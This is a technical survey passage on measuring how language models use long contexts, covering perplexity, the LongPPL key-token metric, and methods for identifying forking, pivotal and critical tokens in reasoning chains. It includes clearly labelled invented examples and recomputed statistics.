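In *Extending the Context of Pretrained LLMs by Dropping Their Positional Embeddings*, Gelberg, Eguchi and colleagues (2025) tested YaRN on texts up to twice the training length, with no further training. YaRN is a popular method that compresses RoPE's slow rotations and leaves the fast ones nearly unchanged. As a control, the researchers cropped the input to the training length, so the model could not use anything earlier. Perplexity held steady in both cases, but the model could not retrieve a needle placed far from the question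 in either.

They argue that attention heads that find a token by its position, such as the previous token, rely on fast rotations, while heads that match content rely on slow ones. YaRN therefore preserves the local patterns that matter most for perplexity but shifts attention among distant tokens.

Gelberg and colleagues also trained several half-billion-parameter models and tested them on three retrieval tasks from RULER at twice the training length. An ALiBi model succeeded between 0% and 5.2% of the time, depending on the task. A YaRN model scored 0.5% when it had to find the needle for one particular key, but 17.8% and 14.6% on the other two tasks. All of these models were weak, and even the best, which used the paper's new method, scored no more than 42%. In a separate needle test on a 360-million-parameter model with far more training, YaRN scored 48%, so a model using it can sometimes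 retrieve distant text.

### Comparing models with different training

Hu and colleagues asked whether perplexity ranks long-context models correctly. They measured the perplexity of three models with windows of at least 100,000 tokens on 50 books, in chunks of 76,000 tokens. They then tested the models on summarizing meetings, answering questions about long stories (NarrativeQA) and retrieval. For the retrieval test, they gave the models a list of 3,200 people and the names of their cats, and asked for the name of one person's cat.

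| Model | Average loss on books | Meeting summaries | NarrativeQA | Retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YaRN-7B-128K | 1.878 | 19.8 | 16.8 | 6.5% |
| LongLoRA-7B-100K | 2.002 | 21.5 | 18.4 | 48.5% |
| Yi-6B-200K | 2.069 | 20.5 | 14.5 | 38% |
| Llama 2 7B | 1.935 | not tested | not tested | not tested |

Hu and colleagues call the first column perplexity, but their formula leaves out the exponential, so the values are average losses. The corresponding perplexities run from 6.5 to 7.9. YaRN had the lowest loss but by far the worst retrieval. LongLoRA did best on every task.

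Llama 2 predicted each token from only the previous 4,000, but its loss was lower than that of two models that had access to up to 76,000. The researchers didn't test Llama 2 on the tasks, though we can safely assume it would have failed the one with the list of cats, because it couldn't have taken in the whole list.

They also scored Llama 2 by a more favourable method. Nearly all its predictions had a full 4,000 tokens of context, while the other models began each chunk with none. This difference can't easily explain Llama 2's lead of 0.067 nats over LongLoRA, because only about 5% of the tokens in a 76,000-token chunk have fewer than 4,000 tokens before them. To account for the lead, the shorter context would have had to raise LongLoRA's loss on those tokens by an average of about 1.3 nats.

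The comparison shows that a model can use local text to achieve a competitive loss on books. It doesn't support the paper's broader claim that there is "no correlation" between perplexity and long-text understanding, because that claim is based on three models with different training. Yi also uses its own tokenizer, so its loss per token isn't comparable with the others'.

### When perplexity does track performance

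Lu and colleagues suspected that earlier papers had found a disconnect between perplexity and performance on long-text tasks because they compared models that differed in too many ways, so they built every version from the same 7-billion-parameter Llama 2. For the methods that needed fine-tuning, they used the same billion tokens of long text and a standard training recipe. Across their models, lower perplexity generally went with better scores on needle tests, LongBench and RULER. The relationship was clearer with exact attention, as in a standard Transformer, than with approximate attention, which saves computation by restricting which tokens a model can look back at.

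These controls matter because distant text has so little effect on perplexity. Two models with different base models and training data can easily differ in ordinary prediction by more than 0.09 nats, the amount that 28,000 extra tokens of context lowered loss on books. If they share both, more of the difference in perplexity comes from how they handle long text. Exact attention also matters, because a model that can't reach distant text may still predict well from nearby text. The result fits the finding for the OPT models, where perplexity was a good guide to performance within a family with shared data and training.

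LongLoRA is an example of how much training can matter. In the comparison by Hu and colleagues, it was the best of the three models on every task. In the controlled study by Lu and colleagues, it had one of the worst perplexities (9.89) and scored only 3.5% on RULER. Lu and colleagues suggest that LongLoRA is sensitive to the training procedure, and concede that using a fixed training recipe may favour some methods.

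The rank correlation between low perplexity at 32,000 tokens and a high RULER score, calculated from the paper's overview of ten versions, is about 0.85. But much of it comes from the contrast between versions that work reasonably well and versions that hardly work at all. Among the five fine-tuned versions with exact attention, the correlation is close to zero, so perplexity was little help in telling which of them was best. Position interpolation and YaRN, for example, both had a perplexity of 5.85 but scored 57.7% and 37.0% on RULER.

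LM-Infinite is a clear exception. Like StreamingLLM, it keeps a few tokens from the start of the text and a window of recent ones. The table compares it with a fine-tuned version that uses exact attention and Dynamic NTK, another adjustment to RoPE.

| Text length | LM-Infinite, perplexity | LM-Infinite, RULER | Dynamic NTK, perplexity | Dynamic NTK, RULER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | 6.30 | 81% | 6.32 | 87% |
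| 8,000 | 6.25 | 30% | 6.09 | 78% |
| 16,000 | 6.45 | 18% | 5.92 | 70% |
| 32,000 | 6.71 | 12% | 5.79 | 59% |

From 4,000 to 8,000 tokens, LM-Infinite's perplexity improved slightly while its RULER score fell from 81% to 30%. At 8,000 tokens, it trailed the other model by 48 percentage points on RULER but by only 0.026 nats in average loss.

Even for Dynamic NTK, the two measures moved in opposite directions as texts got longer. More context makes the average token easier to predict, but it also gives a model more text to search through for an answer. Falling perplexity is therefore not evidence that a model uses a long text as reliably as a short one.

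### Better than broken

A model's perplexity can also improve greatly while the model remains unable to do a task. In *How Data Shapes RoPE Frequency Usage*, Wu, Liu and Jadbabaie (2026) gave the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 long sequences of arithmetic problems, using random numbers of one to five digits. The model's perplexity was about 2 within its window of 4,096 tokens and rose above 100 beyond it. Extending the window to 16,384 tokens with position interpolation lowered perplexity to 15.38 in the second half of the sequence, but the model still got few answers exactly right. Its perplexity on answer tokens was about 16, worse than the 10 it would get by giving each digit the same probability.

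This experiment tests whether the model can still tell neighbouring positions apart, not whether it uses distant text, because each problem contains everything needed to solve it. Interpolation by a factor of 4 makes adjacent tokens look a quarter of a step apart, and arithmetic depends on lining up the right digits. That precision matters less in ordinary prose, which may be why interpolation barely affects perplexity there.

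A perplexity of 15.38 was also not low for this task. On the first 2,048 tokens, the original model had a perplexity of 2.09, while the interpolated version had 18.37. The damage did raise perplexity, and the result looks good only when compared with a model that had failed completely.

Wu and colleagues present the 15.38 as overall perplexity, but it may cover only answer tokens. Their published values average 16.0 over the whole sequence, the same as the answer-token figure. The random numbers in each problem carry about 18 nats of unpredictable information. If those tokens counted, the original model could reach a perplexity of 2 only if each problem were at least about 25 tokens long, and a typical one is shorter. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that easy tokens were hiding bad answers in the average.

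In 2023, Pal and colleagues recommended using perplexity alongside tasks that test what a model can do with its context. Later work on position encoding has done this. Gelberg and colleagues report needle tests and LongBench scores as well as perplexity, and Wu and colleagues report the share of exactly correct answers at each position in the text.

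## Finding the tokens that depend on distant context

To compute LongPPL, we first have to find the tokens that depend on distant text. In a retrieval test, we know which tokens these are because the test's designers put them there. *What is Wrong with Perplexity for Long-context Language Modeling?* (Fang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) proposes a rule for finding them in ordinary text.

### Answer tokens and the rest

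Fang and colleagues began with the LongEval lines test, where a correct reply names the requested line and then gives its number. The name follows from the question, so only the number requires finding the right entry in the list. They computed perplexity separately on the answer tokens (the number) and on the other tokens, at 15 prompt lengths from 2,000 to 28,000 tokens. The table shows the results at four of those lengths for Yi-6B-200K and for CLEX-7B-64K, a version of Llama 2 with an extended context window.

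| Model | Prompt length | Accuracy | Perplexity, answer tokens | Perplexity, other tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yi | 2,000 | 100% | 1.49 | 2.15 |
| Yi | 9,000 | 64% | 2.00 | 2.20 |
| Yi | 19,000 | 46% | 2.39 | 2.23 |
| Yi | 28,000 | 48% | 2.08 | 2.24 |
| CLEX | 2,000 | 82% | 1.31 | 2.22 |
| CLEX | 9,000 | 62% | 1.43 | 2.16 |
| CLEX | 19,000 | 46% | 1.89 | 2.15 |
| CLEX | 28,000 | 24% | 2.59 | 2.24 |

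Over all 15 lengths, the published values give a correlation between accuracy and answer-token perplexity of −0.91 for Yi and −0.93 for CLEX. Fang and colleagues report that perplexity on the other tokens has almost no correlation with accuracy. That is roughly right for CLEX, at −0.35, but the same calculation gives −0.74 for Yi. Yi's perplexity on those tokens varied little, however, from 2.12 to 2.27. This is a difference of 0.07 nats, compared with 0.49 nats for the answer tokens.

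Part of these correlations comes from prompt length, since any two quantities that drift with length will correlate. One result for CLEX is better evidence. At 3,000 tokens, its accuracy fell to 34% and its answer-token perplexity jumped to 2.33, then at 4,000 tokens its accuracy recovered to 84% and its perplexity came back down.

Unsurprisingly, a model answers correctly when it gives the correct answer a high probability. The experiment is useful because it shows how few tokens indicate whether the model will answer correctly. Fang and colleagues turned to ordinary text to find out whether the loss on such tokens predicts performance on anything other than the same test.

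### How LongPPL selects tokens

To find the tokens that depend on distant text, Fang and colleagues have a model predict each token twice, once from all the earlier text and once from only the last K tokens. The long-short difference (LSD) is the gain in log probability from the longer context:

$$\text{LSD}_i = \ln p(x_i \mid \text{all earlier text}) - \ln p(x_i \mid \text{last } K \text{ tokens})$$

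This equals the fall in the token's loss when the model gets the distant text. The long-context likelihood (LCL) is the first term on its own, which is the token's loss with the sign reversed:

$$\text{LCL}_i = \ln p(x_i \mid \text{all earlier text})$$

A token is a key token if its LSD is above 2 and its LCL is above −2, with K set to 4,096. The first condition means that distant text makes the token more than e² (about 7.4) times as probable. The second means that the token's probability with that text is above e⁻² (about 13.5%). A key token's probability without the distant text is therefore below about 13.5%.

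Here is an example with invented numbers, in which each word is one token of a long government report.

| Token | Probability, all earlier text | Probability, last 4,096 tokens | LSD | LCL | Key token? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "of" | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.01 | −0.05 | no |
| "pilot" | 0.40 | 0.10 | 1.39 | −0.92 | no |
| "417" | 0.02 | 0.001 | 3.00 | −3.91 | no |
| "Alvarez" | 0.60 | 0.01 | 4.09 | −0.51 | yes |
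| "Tacoma" | 0.80 | 0.05 | 2.77 | −0.22 | yes |

The model predicts "of" easily with or without the distant text, and that text helps too little with "pilot". It makes "417" twenty times more probable, but the model still gives that token only a 2% probability, which is too low to qualify. The remaining tokens are the names of a witness and a city that the report last mentioned many pages earlier.

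The model that makes this selection is called the evaluator model, and it need not be the model under test. For the main results, Fang and colleagues used Qwen2-72B-Instruct, an open model with a window of 128,000 tokens. The model under test then reads the whole text, and LongPPL is its perplexity on the set S of key tokens:

$$\text{LongPPL} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{i \in S}\ln p(x_i \mid x_{<i})\right)$$

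If a model gives "Alvarez" a probability of 0.5 and "Tacoma" 0.2, its LongPPL on the example is 3.16. When the tested model and the evaluator model have different tokenizers, LongPPL includes only the tested model's tokens whose text falls within the evaluator's key tokens.

Predicting every token from exactly 4,096 earlier ones would be slow, so the researchers move the short window in steps of 1,024. With an evaluator model of 8 billion parameters, LongPPL takes three to four times as long to compute as perplexity, but the evaluator has to select the tokens only once for each text.

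The rule can be checked on LongEval, where the answer tokens are known. With the open model Mixtral-8x7B as the evaluator, most answer tokens had an LSD above 2 and most other tokens had one below 0.5. LSD alone separated answer tokens from the others with 85.6% accuracy, and the two conditions together reached 98.2%. But the thresholds came from these same LongEval experiments, so this is not an independent test. It is also an easy case, since the answer is a number that the model can get only by copying it from the list. The government reports on which LongPPL is computed have no comparable answer key. Fewer than 10% of their tokens had an LSD above 2.

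### Nine models and three benchmarks

Fang and colleagues computed LongPPL and ordinary perplexity for nine open models on 50 government reports, using up to 32,000 tokens from each. They correlated both measures with the models' scores on LongBench, LongEval and RULER. A negative correlation means models with lower perplexity tended to score higher.

| Measure | LongBench | LongEval | RULER |
|---|---|---|---|
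| LongPPL | −0.96 (−0.99 to −0.82) | −0.90 (−0.98 to −0.59) | −0.90 (−0.98 to −0.59) |
| Perplexity | −0.18 (−0.75 to 0.55) | 0.24 (−0.50 to 0.78) | 0.27 (−0.48 to 0.79) |

The paper doesn't give confidence intervals. The ranges in brackets are 95% intervals calculated with Fisher's transformation, a standard method for correlations. The intervals for the two measures don't overlap on any benchmark, so LongPPL was clearly the better guide to these nine models. But the results don't show that perplexity is uninformative. Its interval on LongBench runs from a fairly strong correlation in the expected direction to a moderate one in the wrong direction.

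Even these intervals are probably too narrow, because the method treats the models as independent. Two of them are versions of Qwen, and FILM-7B is a fine-tuned version of Mistral-7B. The LongPPL values also cluster, with three models at 2.66 or 2.67 and another three above 3.1. Much of the correlation may therefore come from differences between a few groups of models.

The comparison was also a somewhat unfair test of perplexity, because the nine models split text into tokens differently. The four highest perplexities (4.82 to 5.29) belong to Phi-3-small, the two Qwen models and Yi, which have the largest vocabularies. Bits per byte would have been a fairer measure.

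But I doubt it would have closed the gap. The other five models all have vocabularies of 32,000 tokens, and among them CLEX (4.04) and Yarn (4.06) have lower perplexities than Mistral-7B (4.14) and FILM-7B (4.35). On LongPPL, CLEX (3.28) and Yarn (3.47) do much worse than Mistral-7B (2.48) and FILM-7B (2.28).

Perplexity can miss this because key tokens are less than a tenth of the text. The best and worst LongPPL values, 1.99 and 3.47, differ by 0.56 nats per key token, which adds less than 0.06 nats to the average loss over all tokens. The nine models' average losses differ by as much as 0.39 nats for all reasons combined.

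### Simpler rules that work less well

When Fang and colleagues dropped the condition on LCL and kept every token with an LSD above 2, the correlation with benchmark scores nearly vanished. Distant text makes each of the tokens that the LCL condition would have removed at least 7.4 times more probable, but that isn't enough to predict them. The paper's description of these tokens as hard to predict whatever the context therefore can't be quite right. Because their losses are high, a few of them can dominate the average, and the score then mostly reflects how models handle text that even the evaluator model predicts badly.

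Weighting the tokens instead of selecting them also worked poorly. Each token's weight was the ratio of its two probabilities, capped at 5, as in LongCE, a training loss from the same paper. The correlations were −0.43 with LongBench, −0.23 with LongEval and −0.19 with RULER. Most tokens gain little or nothing from distant text, but they still have a weight of about 1. If 5% of tokens had the maximum weight and the rest had a weight of 1, that 5% would make up only 21% of the total weight.

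A third alternative was to measure perplexity on phrases of three or more words that recurred in the input. Its correlations with the three benchmarks were −0.44, −0.11 and −0.05. This method resembles the rule that Arora and colleagues used to study recall, but it doesn't exclude common phrases or require any distance between the repeats. Many of the tokens it selects can therefore be predicted without distant text, so the result doesn't show how well a stricter rule would do.

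The exact thresholds mattered less. Lowering the LSD threshold from 2 to 1 weakened the correlations with LongEval and RULER to −0.79 and −0.75. With the other two threshold combinations that Fang and colleagues tried, every correlation was −0.92 or stronger.

### Agreement with the evaluator model

The condition on LCL also raises a doubt about what LongPPL measures. The condition keeps only tokens that the evaluator model predicts reasonably well, so a model could score well simply by predicting like the evaluator. LongPPL can also miss skills that the evaluator lacks. If a stronger model can connect two passages and the evaluator can't, the score leaves out the tokens that depend on that connection.

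The effect is most obvious when each model selects its own key tokens. Eight of the nine models then had a LongPPL between 1.64 and 1.75, and Yarn had 1.92, so the measure hardly distinguished them. A model that can't use a distant passage gives a low probability to the tokens that depend on it, so they don't count as its key tokens, which by definition have a loss below 2 nats.

The published values suggest that LongPPL does not mainly reward similarity to the evaluator model, since Qwen2-7B and Mistral-7B each ranked lower when a model from their own family selected the tokens. Qwen2-7B was joint fourth with Qwen2-72B as the evaluator and second with Mistral Large 2. Mistral-7B was sixth with Mistral Large 2 and third with Qwen2-72B. Mixtral came first and Yarn last with both evaluators, and also with the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B. With Llama-3.1-8B as the evaluator, LongPPL's correlations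 with the three benchmarks were −0.96, −0.89 and −0.90.

This makes a simple bias towards related models unlikely. But strong models may resemble one another in ways unrelated to distant text, and comparing different models can't rule that out. A better test is to change one model's access to distant text and keep everything else the same.

In *Rethinking the Role of Efficient Attention in Hybrid Architectures*, Qiao, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested hybrid models in which half the layers use attention over the whole text and the other half use a more efficient method, such as attention to only the latest 128 tokens. When they limited the full-attention layers to about 2,048 tokens, LongPPL rose sharply in every model. Limiting the efficient layers in the same way made little difference. LongPPL therefore depends on whether a model can reach distant text.

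LongPPL also falls when a model improves in other ways. *Don't Stop Long-Context Continual Pre-Training Too Early* (Qiao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) also reports a counterpart, ShortPPL, for tokens that the evaluator model predicts better without the distant text. Averaging the parameters of the last four saved versions of a model lowered both LongPPL and ShortPPL. A model that improves at prediction in general will also do better on key tokens, as might one that saw the same government reports in training. LongPPL can't separate these effects from better use of distant text, because it never measures the tested model's loss without that text.

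### Results from other models

The two papers by Qiao, Xu and colleagues come from a different group than the one that developed LongPPL, and both compare LongPPL with benchmark scores. In the study of hybrids, Qiao and colleagues removed position information from the full-attention layers of one design. LongPPL fell substantially, while average loss on web text barely changed. RULER scores at 16,000 tokens rose from 35.3 to 44.8 in a model with 0.22 billion parameters and from 46.1 to 52.9 in one with 0.66 billion. Average scores on 19 short-text benchmarks changed by less than 0.2 points.

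This looks like the invented example at the start, with equal average losses and unequal skill, except that the two losses came from different texts. The researchers used the web text to measure prediction in short contexts, so its average loss was unlikely to reflect better use of distant text.

In the second paper, Qiao and colleagues trained a model with 1.22 billion parameters on about 100 billion tokens, in sequences of 32,000. During training, LongPPL fell along a predictable curve and RULER scores generally rose, which suggests that LongPPL could be useful for monitoring a training run. But almost any two measures of quality improve together while a model is still learning, so this is weak evidence that LongPPL can rank finished models from different developers. The evidence for that still seems to come from the original nine models.

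### Key tokens are easier than average

The nine models' LongPPL values ranged from 1.99 to 3.47, below their ordinary perplexities of 3.59 to 5.29 on the same reports. The models typically gave a key token a probability of 29% to 50%, compared with 19% to 28% for tokens in general. So most key tokens do not have high loss for a model that has read the whole text.

The selection rule partly guarantees this result because it discards tokens on which the evaluator model's loss is above 2 nats, but the guarantee doesn't extend to every tested model. When Mistral Large 2 selected the tokens, Yarn's LongPPL was 4.51, above its ordinary perplexity of 4.06. A weak model can do worse on these tokens than on average because it fails to use the text that makes them easy to predict.

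### Many small gains and a few large ones

The finding that fewer than 10% of tokens depend strongly on distant text seems to conflict with *What Kinds of Tokens Benefit from Distant Text?*. That study scored six books with Yi, YaRN and LongLoRA and counted how many tokens became more probable each time the context doubled. Doubling the context from 2,000 to 4,000 tokens made 53% to 55% of tokens more probable, and doubling it from 32,000 to 64,000 still did so for 40% to 45%.

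The study counted any improvement, however small, while a key token has to gain at least 2 nats. When the context doubled from 32,000 to 64,000 tokens, between 35% and 42% of tokens became less probable, and the share that improved was only 3 to 4 percentage points larger. If extra context changed the probabilities at random, about half of the tokens that changed would still count as benefiting.

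The average loss fell by 0.05 to 0.07 nats when the context grew from 4,000 to 32,000 tokens, which roughly limits how many tokens can have improved a lot. If no tokens had got worse, at most about 3% could have improved by 2 nats or more. Some did get worse, so the true share could be higher. Still, the results are consistent with a few tokens improving a great deal and many others changing slightly in both directions. The measurements come from books, and the share of tokens with large gains may well differ in government reports.

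Nouns and adjectives gained most, while function words and punctuation usually gained least. The first token of a word generally gained more than the later ones, which a model can often predict from the beginning of the word. A token's gain also tended to rise with how often its five-token sequence appeared in the added text compared with the text already in view (rank correlations between 0.31 and 0.53).

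Some of the gains may not come from useful information. As the context grew, the models' predictions became more concentrated, even at positions where their first guess was wrong. This extra confidence lowers the loss when the first guess is right, but it is less likely to produce a key token. A key token starts with a probability below 13.5%, so it usually wasn't a strong favourite, and more confidence in the same favourites would tend to make it less probable.

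### A test on short worked solutions

LongPPL did worse than ordinary perplexity in a test far from its original purpose. In *Effective Reasoning Chains Reduce Intrinsic Dimensionality*, Prasad, Joshi and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Gemma-3 4B, an open Google model, on solutions to school mathematics problems in 14 styles, from bare answers to computer programs and long explanations with repeated checks. They compared how well different measures predicted the model's accuracy after training on each style.

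Lower perplexity of the solutions under the model before fine-tuning went with higher accuracy afterward, with a rank correlation of 0.82. For LongPPL, the correlation was 0.60 with a short context of 64 tokens and 0.62 with one of 256. For the paper's own measure, the smallest number of trainable parameters the model needed to learn a style to a set accuracy, it was 0.93.

Prasad and colleagues suggest that the solutions fit within the short context in both settings, so a correction for distant text had nothing to add. Their figures for average length don't support this. Eleven of the 14 styles average more than 64 tokens, and eight average more than 256. The explanation is more plausible for the shortest styles. A bare answer averages about nine tokens, which leaves very little text to select key tokens from.

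The test also compares different texts under the same model, whereas Fang and colleagues designed LongPPL to compare different models on the same tokens. Each style therefore has its own key tokens, and a low score could mean that those tokens happen to be easy. Prasad and colleagues also don't say which evaluator model selected the tokens. If it was Gemma itself, the selection would have had the same flaw that made the nine models nearly indistinguishable.

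Fourteen styles are too few to establish that LongPPL is the worse predictor. The approximate 95% intervals overlap, running from 0.1 to 0.86 for LongPPL with the 64-token context and from 0.5 to 0.94 for perplexity. But the test gives no reason to prefer LongPPL for texts of a few hundred tokens, where the steps that determine an answer may depend on something only a line or two earlier.

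## Finding the tokens on which a chain of reasoning turns

Researchers have two main ways to find the important tokens in a worked solution. Some use entropy to find the positions where the model spreads its probability across several possible next tokens. Others change a token, let the model finish the solution, and check whether the answer is still right. The two methods pick out mostly different tokens, though papers often call both sets "critical".

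### Forking tokens

In *Beyond the 80/20 Rule*, Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025) had Qwen3-8B, an open model from Alibaba, write solutions to the AIME problems of 2024 and 2025. They computed the entropy at more than a million token positions. At about half of them, the most likely token had a probability of at least 99%. Wang and colleagues call the 20% with an entropy above 0.672 nats "forking tokens", because the model could go in several directions from there.

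The words with the highest average entropy were mostly connectives, such as "however", "since", "thus" and "wait", along with words that introduce an assumption, such as "suppose". Word endings, fragments of code and parts of mathematical expressions had the lowest. Because the ranking averages over all of a word's occurrences, it shows which words usually appear at uncertain positions, but not what share of forking tokens they make up. A number that is usually easy to predict could still be a fork in some places.

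To test whether forks matter, Wang and colleagues varied the sampling temperature, which controls how strongly a model favours its most probable tokens. Lowering the temperature only at forks hurt AIME scores more than lowering it only elsewhere. Raising it at forks worked much better than raising it elsewhere, which could turn the text into nonsense. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because when a model already gives a token 99% probability, lowering the temperature changes almost nothing and raising it can only add mistakes. The test does show that sampling can be more random at forks without much harm.

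### Reinforcement learning on a fifth of the tokens

Their main experiment concerns reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. In this kind of training, a model writes several solutions to each problem, and a program checks the final answers. A right answer earns a reward r of 1 and a wrong one earns 0. The training method then computes an advantage for each solution i by comparing its reward with those of the other solutions to the same problem:

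$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

If 4 of 16 solutions are right, each right one has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one has −0.58. Every token in a solution gets that solution's advantage, so training makes all the tokens of a right solution more probable and all the tokens of a wrong one less probable, including tokens that did not affect the outcome.

Wang and colleagues trained three Qwen3 base models on about 17,000 mathematics problems, using only the 20% of tokens with the highest entropy in each batch to update the model. They compared the results with DAPO, the same method applied to all tokens. The table gives accuracy in percent.

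| Base model | Six-benchmark average, all tokens | Six-benchmark average, forks only | AIME 2024, all tokens | AIME 2024, forks only | AIME 2025, all tokens | AIME 2025, forks only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 53.7 | 54.2 | 33.3 | 34.6 | 25.4 | 26.3 |
| Qwen3-14B | 61.4 | 64.4 | 45.2 | 50.4 | 38.1 | 42.9 |
| Qwen3-32B | 66.6 | 70.7 | 55.8 | 63.5 | 45.6 | 56.7 |

Training the 8B model on only the 80% of tokens with the lowest entropy made it much worse. Wang and colleagues conclude that high-entropy tokens account for nearly all of what reinforcement learning adds to reasoning.

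I think this is slightly overstated, because low-entropy tokens contribute little to training anyway. He, Wu and colleagues (2026) show in *Where Hindsight Credit Can Reside* that the push on a chosen token is proportional to its advantage times one minus its probability. For a token with a probability of 99%, the second factor is only 0.01. Leaving out such tokens therefore loses little, and training on them alone teaches the model little, whether or not they decide answers.

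That can't explain why the two larger models did better without the low-entropy tokens. Wang and colleagues suggest that training on all tokens makes a model settle too early on a few ways of solving problems, and they found that entropy was lower throughout such training. The models trained on forks also wrote longer solutions, by 24% for the 32B model and 61% for the 14B. Longer solutions alone don't explain the improvement, since the 8B model's solutions grew by 37% but its average score rose by only half a point.

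The largest gains came on AIME, which has 30 problems a year. A gain of 7.7 points on AIME 2024 is therefore a little over two problems. The method also beat DAPO on Llama-3.1-8B, but both versions scored so low on AIME that Wang and colleagues find this result less convincing.

### A search through one solution

Entropy shows where a model might write something else, but not whether that would change the answer. To find out, researchers stop a solution after some token and have the model complete it many times. The fraction of completions that end in the right answer estimates the chance of success from that point.

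This example uses invented numbers. A model has to multiply 17 by 24 and writes "Since 24 is 25 minus 1, this is 425 minus 17, or 418." The right answer is 408. Each word, number and comma is one token, and the full stop is not counted. The table shows the five most interesting tokens.

| Token | Probability | Entropy at that position | Chance of a right answer before | Chance of a right answer after |
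|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Since" | 0.40 | 1.33 | 60% | 60% |
| "25" | 0.40 | 1.09 | 60% | 81% |
| "425" | 0.90 | 0.39 | 81% | 90% |
| "17" | 0.999 | 0.01 | 90% | 90% |
| "418" | 0.06 | 0.39 | 90% | 0% |

The model could have opened with "First", "We" or "To" and done equally well. With "25", it started on an easy method. If it had instead split 24 into 20 plus 4 or into 12 times 2, it would have succeeded only 46% of the time. It then multiplied correctly but made a mistake in the subtraction, where it had given the right number a probability of 0.90.

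The chance of success before a token is an average over everything the model might write there:

$$P(\text{right}) = \sum_v p(v)\,S(v)$$

p(v) is the probability that the model writes token v, and S(v) is its chance of success if it does. At "25", the overall chance of success is 0.40 × 0.81 + 0.60 × 0.46 = 0.60.

Testing every position takes a lot of compute, so *Phi-4 Technical Report* (2024), which describes a 14-billion-parameter model from Microsoft, uses a shortcut called pivotal token search. A pivotal token is one that changes the chance of success by at least a set threshold, such as 20 percentage points. The search compares the chance of success at the start and end of a passage. If they differ by less than the threshold, it stops searching that passage. Otherwise, it cuts the passage in half and repeats the comparison on each half, until it reaches single tokens.

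In the example, the chance of success goes from 60% to 0%, so the search splits the 15 tokens after "minus 1,". The first seven tokens raise the chance from 60% to 81%. Within those, "Since 24 is" changes nothing, and two more splits isolate "25". In the last eight tokens, "this is 425 minus" adds only 9 percentage points, so the search drops it and narrows the rest to "418". The search estimates the chance of success at 9 positions instead of 16, and the saving is much greater in a long solution.

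The search can miss tokens. If a passage contains a good choice followed by a bad one, their effects can cancel, and the search then does not test the points within the passage. Sampling error can also hide a token. With 64 completions at each point, the estimated change at "25" would have a standard error of about 8 percentage points, so the estimate could easily fall below the threshold if the search were repeated.

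The Phi-4 report gives a real example, in which GPT-4o solves a problem from MATH, a set of competition problems. GPT-4o started with a 31% chance of success. The word "negative" turned a likely failure into a likely success, and a later "(a)" put the solution at risk again. The model had given these tokens probabilities of 0.31 and 0.12. Many other tokens were much less probable than "negative" but had little effect, so a search for high-loss tokens would have found mostly irrelevant ones.

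Pivotal tokens often aren't mistakes. In another of the report's examples, the model can solve an equation by cross-multiplying or by multiplying both sides by each denominator in turn. Both methods are valid, but this model is more reliable when it cross-multiplies.

### Points of no return

Lin, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *Critical Tokens Matter*, looked only at wrong solutions. After each token, they had the model write 64 completions. They define the critical token as the first one after which all 64 completions are wrong and the success rate stays below 5% after every later token. In the multiplication example, the critical token is "418".

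Almost all of 200 wrong solutions by Llama-3-8B contained a critical token. Half the solutions were to problems from MATH and half to problems from GSM8K, a set of school word problems. The critical token was often not the one that human annotators had marked as the error. In the 100 GSM8K solutions, the two differed in 65, with the critical token before the marked error in 33 and after it in 32. In the 100 MATH solutions, they differed in 87, with the critical token before the marked error in 56 and after it in 31.

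A critical token can come before any error if the model can't correctly finish what that token begins. In one solution, the word "owed" led to a wrong answer every time, while "paid" in the same place often led to the right one. If the critical token comes after the error, the model could still have reached the right answer between the two.

When Lin and colleagues made the model choose a different token in place of the critical one, about 30% of single attempts succeeded, and more than 90% of problems had at least one success in 64 attempts. Some improvement was certain, because the critical token is defined as the first one after which no completion succeeded, so at least one completion from just before it had normally been right. The size of the improvement is more informative, but judging it requires a comparison with replacing other tokens. *Finding the Cracks* (2026) makes that comparison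 on 100 wrong solutions to MATH problems, using paraphrases to find the critical tokens. Replacing those tokens raised accuracy considerably more than replacing random ones.

### Training on critical and pivotal tokens

Several groups have used these tokens to train models. Phi-4's developers used direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model to favour one text over another, usually comparing whole answers. They instead paired single tokens that could follow the same partial solution, one that raised the chance of success and one that lowered it. This training raised Phi-4's score from 77.1% to 80.5% on MATH and from 47.3% to 53.6% on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions.

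A more ordinary round of DPO, in which GPT-4o judged whole answers, reached 77.6% and 52.4% by itself. The pivotal pairs clearly helped with mathematics. But the two rounds used different questions and standards for what counts as better, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the gain came from isolating single tokens.

Testing every token in the training data would have taken too much compute, because 64 completions per position meant generating about 580,000 extra tokens for each GSM8K solution and 7.6 million for each MATH solution. Lin and colleagues instead fine-tuned one copy of a model on correct solutions and another on incorrect ones. A token is likely to be critical if the second copy assigns it a much higher probability than the first does, and their version of DPO penalizes such tokens more heavily.

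Averaged over three models, this version scored 77.2% on GSM8K and 33.4% on 500 problems from MATH. The better of two ordinary DPO runs scored 71.3% and 30.5%. A DPO variant called RPO achieved most of this gain without finding critical tokens. It adds ordinary next-token training on the correct solutions, and it scored 75.4% and 32.3%.

Ruan, Li and colleagues (2025) make the most direct comparison with entropy in *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning via Selective Critical Token Fine-Tuning*. They started with correct solutions that a model had generated by always picking the most probable token. At each position, they replaced that token with the second most probable one, let the model finish the solution, and then did the same with the third. If both replacements led to wrong answers, they counted the original token as critical. Between 6.7% and 11.6% of tokens were critical, depending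 on the model.

They then fine-tuned each model on its own correct solutions to GSM8K problems, using all tokens, only the critical tokens, or an equal number of high-entropy tokens. The table shows average accuracy in percent on 11 sets of mathematics problems.

| Model | Before fine-tuning | All tokens | High-entropy tokens | Critical tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 43.3 | 49.3 | 50.1 | 55.1 |
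| Qwen2.5-7B | 48.3 | 52.8 | 55.4 | 59.2 |
| Qwen3-8B | 60.0 | 61.1 | 60.7 | 63.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 27.8 | 38.7 | 37.8 | 39.2 |
| OLMo2-7B | 33.2 | 39.7 | 39.3 | 42.3 |

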